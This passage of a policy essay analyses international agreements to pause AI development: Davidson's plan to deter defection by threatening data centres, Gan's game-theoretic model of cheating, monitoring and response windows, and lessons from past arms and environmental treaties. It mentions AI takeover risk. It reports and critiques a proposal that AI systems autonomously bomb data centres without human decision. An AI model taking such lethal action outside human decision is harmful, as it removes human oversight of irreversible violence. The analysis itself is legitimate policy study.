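Davidson doubts that governments could act fast enough. If inspectors took several days to notice a violation, the defector might already have finished, or have copied its models and methods to a safe place before losing its data centres. It could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for flaws in the monitoring equipment. It might also disable the remote switches and fly in troops to defend the sites.

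If a third power such as Europe caught up, its data centres would have to be within reach of both the United States and China. The United States could destroy only some of those data centres itself and would have to rely on China to destroy the rest. China and Europe could also defect together.

Davidson worries most that a government might choose not to carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because each country fears retaliation if it strikes first. The same fear would discourage a government from destroying its rival's data centres, because it would expect to lose its own. The government would also have to destroy the rival's factories and robots, which could otherwise quickly rebuild the data centres. By the later years of the plan, this would mean wrecking most of both countries' physical economies. Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to relax export controls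 on its chips, and Davidson expects far more pressure against destruction on that scale.

If the United States defected, China would have an additional reason to hesitate before carrying out its threat, because doing so would leave it much further behind. The plan would give the United States less than twice as much compute as China in 2040. In cold storage, the United States would have ten times as much, with 80% of the total against China's 8%. An American president who cared mainly about being ahead of China might see some advantage in a collapse.

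If nobody carried out the threat, Plan A would benefit China, which would have a larger share of compute and full access to American research. Davidson fears that China might then win the race and that a single dictator might rule the world, but he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of such a dictatorship.

He suggests that, as the overhang grows, highly reliable AI systems should bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for a human decision. This would make the threat more believable but mistakes more dangerous. A rival can still be more likely innocent than guilty after a single warning sign, so a system that attacked after one would often destroy the industry of a country that had kept its promises.

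The threat also depends on the consent of the countries that host the data centres. Kyle Corbitt, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, cannot imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in Canada, especially if the government admits that Canada was chosen because the United States could easily attack it. Mowshowitz does not think getting consent would be especially hard if Canada earned enough from the data centres. But a later Canadian government could withdraw consent, and moving the data centres elsewhere would upset the balance.

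### When cheating pays

Gan's invented payoffs for pausing and racing come from a larger game about when such an agreement would hold. In it, two countries consider a joint 36-month pause that would start once AI has automated programming. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower accepts, both countries pay for the monitoring, and each then chooses whether to pause or secretly advance.

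Gan gives survival a value of 1 and control over the world a value of 4. The countries split the 4 equally unless one wins outright. A country's payoff is its chance of avoiding catastrophe times the value of what it would then have, minus its costs.

| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Value if it survives | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
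| It advances undetected while the rival pauses | 20% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Cheating undetected is worth 0.7 more than keeping the agreement. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it starts racing again, because a race is worth more to it than waiting, and the cheat gets only 1.0. With a chance q of discovery, cheating does not pay if

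q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

This requires q to be at least 32%, so inspectors do not have to be nearly certain of catching a cheat. That chance of discovery would remove the incentive to cheat, but a government that tried anyway would succeed about two times in three.

The discovery has to come within the response window, the time before the cheat's advance becomes decisive. If inspectors make discoveries at an average rate of m a month and the window lasts w months, they reach the necessary 32% when

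m = 0.383 / w

With a 12-month window, m is 0.032 discoveries a month, or an average of one every 31 months. In Gan's model, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, while pausing together instead of racing raises it by 1.5. A country will therefore accept monitoring only if m is at most 1.5 / 27, or 0.056 discoveries a month. That rate is enough to deter cheating only if the window lasts at least 6.89 months.

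### Why time runs out

Gan treats the time the follower would need to catch up as the time available to respond if the follower cheats. That time shrinks during the pause even if both countries keep their promises. Their AI stays at the same level, but the stock of chips keeps growing, so a secret project that starts later can move faster.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff from cooperating after that cost |
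|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

From month 18.9, each country expects less value from cooperating than the 1.0 it expects from a race. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but neither government would want to pay for them.

If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last at least until month 31.8. Gan's game would no longer apply after that, because less than five months of the pause would be left, too little time for a cheat to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. If a government needed two months to restart its own programme after a warning, the basis for cooperation would disappear at month 10.9.

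Safety research can lengthen the agreement. If the follower had to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors checked this, cooperation would be safer and therefore worth more to both countries. In Gan's example, the agreement would then last until month 25.5.

The dates also depend on how dangerous governments think AI is. Gan's game uses lower risks than his hazard model. With the hazard model's figures, the leader would at first rather stay paused than race against a rival that cheated, because a race would be so likely to kill everyone. The rival would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it from cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, racing would be safe enough that the leader could believably threaten it, but by month 10.4 monitoring would cost too much. If the risk at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, avoiding a race would be worth less, and cooperation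 would become too expensive almost at once.

Gan chose all the values in the game, including the cost of monitoring, and says that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and control. The dates are useful for comparing arrangements, but they don't predict how long a treaty would last. He also assumes that a country loses its position as soon as its rival overtakes its paused systems. In his example, the leader would still reach top-expert level first after restarting on schedule. If only reaching that level first mattered, the follower would gain much less by cheating.

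### Plan A's five-year hold

The hold in Plan A would last 60 months, more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. It would also begin once AI had reached top-expert level, so a defector would already have systems able to do most research and might need less time to gain a decisive advantage.

Plan A would also make the two countries more alike, and Gan finds that this shortens the agreement. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and with monitoring at its basic cost, that is too short for the countries ever to agree to pause. If their AI were equally capable from the start, a country that secretly advanced would take the lead immediately, so an agreement could work only if winning required a substantial lead. In Gan's example, requiring a six-month lead is not enough, but requiring a 12-month lead lets cooperation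 last until month 12.4.

Gan's game does not include the threat to destroy data centres, but its payoffs can be used to estimate the threat's effect. If carrying out the threat left both countries with a payoff of 0, instead of the 1.0 they get from a race, cheating would be less attractive. A response window of about 4.4 months would then be enough, and cooperation could last until about month 30. But the country that discovered the cheating would get 0 by carrying out the threat, compared with 1.0 by racing or 0.6 by waiting. On these figures it would not carry out the threat, which is Davidson's objection. The threat becomes believable only if leaders think a race would be worse than losing their data centres.

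### Whether limiting chips would stop the clock

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months throughout the pause. In Plan A, compute grows slightly faster than that until 2033, then doubles only every one to three years from 2034, so the hold would take place during the slower period.

Gan's formula for equally capable rivals shows how much this matters. If a country needs a 12-month lead to win, cooperation can last for

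t = (1/γ) × ln[(e^(12γ) − 1) / (e^(6.89γ) − 1)] months

Here γ is the monthly growth of research capacity, which Gan sets at half the growth rate of compute. Of his assumptions, the table changes only the growth of compute.

| Compute doubles every | Source of the rate | Cooperation can last |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Gan's assumption | 12 months |
| 12 months | Plan A from 2034, fastest rate | 22 months |
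| 18 months | Plan A from 2034, middle rate | 31 months |
| 36 months | Plan A from 2034, slowest rate | 60 months |
| Never | A fixed stock of chips | No limit from this cause |

Slower growth helps a lot, and at the slowest rate cooperation would last just long enough for a five-year hold. If governments let companies replace old chips but not add to the total, the window would stop shrinking.

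That works only if better methods do not replace extra chips. The moratorium treaty's drafters cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. If that gain sped up a cheat's research as much as tripling its chips every year, it would equal a doubling of compute every seven and a half months. Cooperation would then last about 15 months, only slightly longer than with Gan's original growth rate.

A limit on chips therefore needs to be combined with slower research, as in the moratorium treaty. Davidson's version would also reduce the problem, because the approved systems would use better methods as they appeared, leaving fewer unused methods for a cheat. But a fixed stock of chips would leave developers with less compute for safer designs and people with fewer of the benefits that Plan A promises.

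### What earlier treaties suggest

Some agreements between rivals have lasted longer than ten years. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty, points to the series of nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. New START, a later agreement in that series, took effect in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It worked as designed for about nine years, until the pandemic stopped inspections in 2020, and continued to work partly until Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

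New START was easier to keep than an AI agreement would be. The United States and Russia both kept enough weapons to retaliate, so a few hidden missiles would not have given either a decisive advantage. The missiles also did not become far more powerful in storage. Even so, the treaty stopped working because of the conflict over Ukraine, which had nothing to do with cheating on warheads.

The Iran nuclear agreement used an idea very close to Gan's response window. Before 2015, Iran could have made enough material for a bomb in two or three months. The agreement limited its uranium and its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, so that this would take about a year. The limits took effect in January 2016, and international inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to them. The United States withdrew in May 2018 anyway, after a new president took office. Iran later exceeded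 the limits, and the time it would need to make enough material for a bomb shrank again. Better inspection would not have saved this agreement, and Plan A would have to survive at least two American presidential elections between 2029 and 2040.

The Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has done much better. It took effect in 1989 and is still in force, and nearly every country belongs to it. It has also survived serious cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned chemical had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell, and no country left the treaty.

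Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett, who explains that environmental treaties last when their terms give countries reasons to join and comply. The Montreal Protocol, for example, restricts trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty and helps poorer members pay to phase them out. Industry could also switch to substitutes, and no government could have used the banned chemicals to dominate its rivals. An AI agreement could copy the trade rules and the payments, but cheating would still have military value.

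According to thezvi, Plan A's citizen's dividend is meant partly to keep the agreement stable, because a president who withdrew would put voters' payments at risk. But the payments depend on a growing stock of chips and robots, so governments could not limit the overhang without also reducing the payments.
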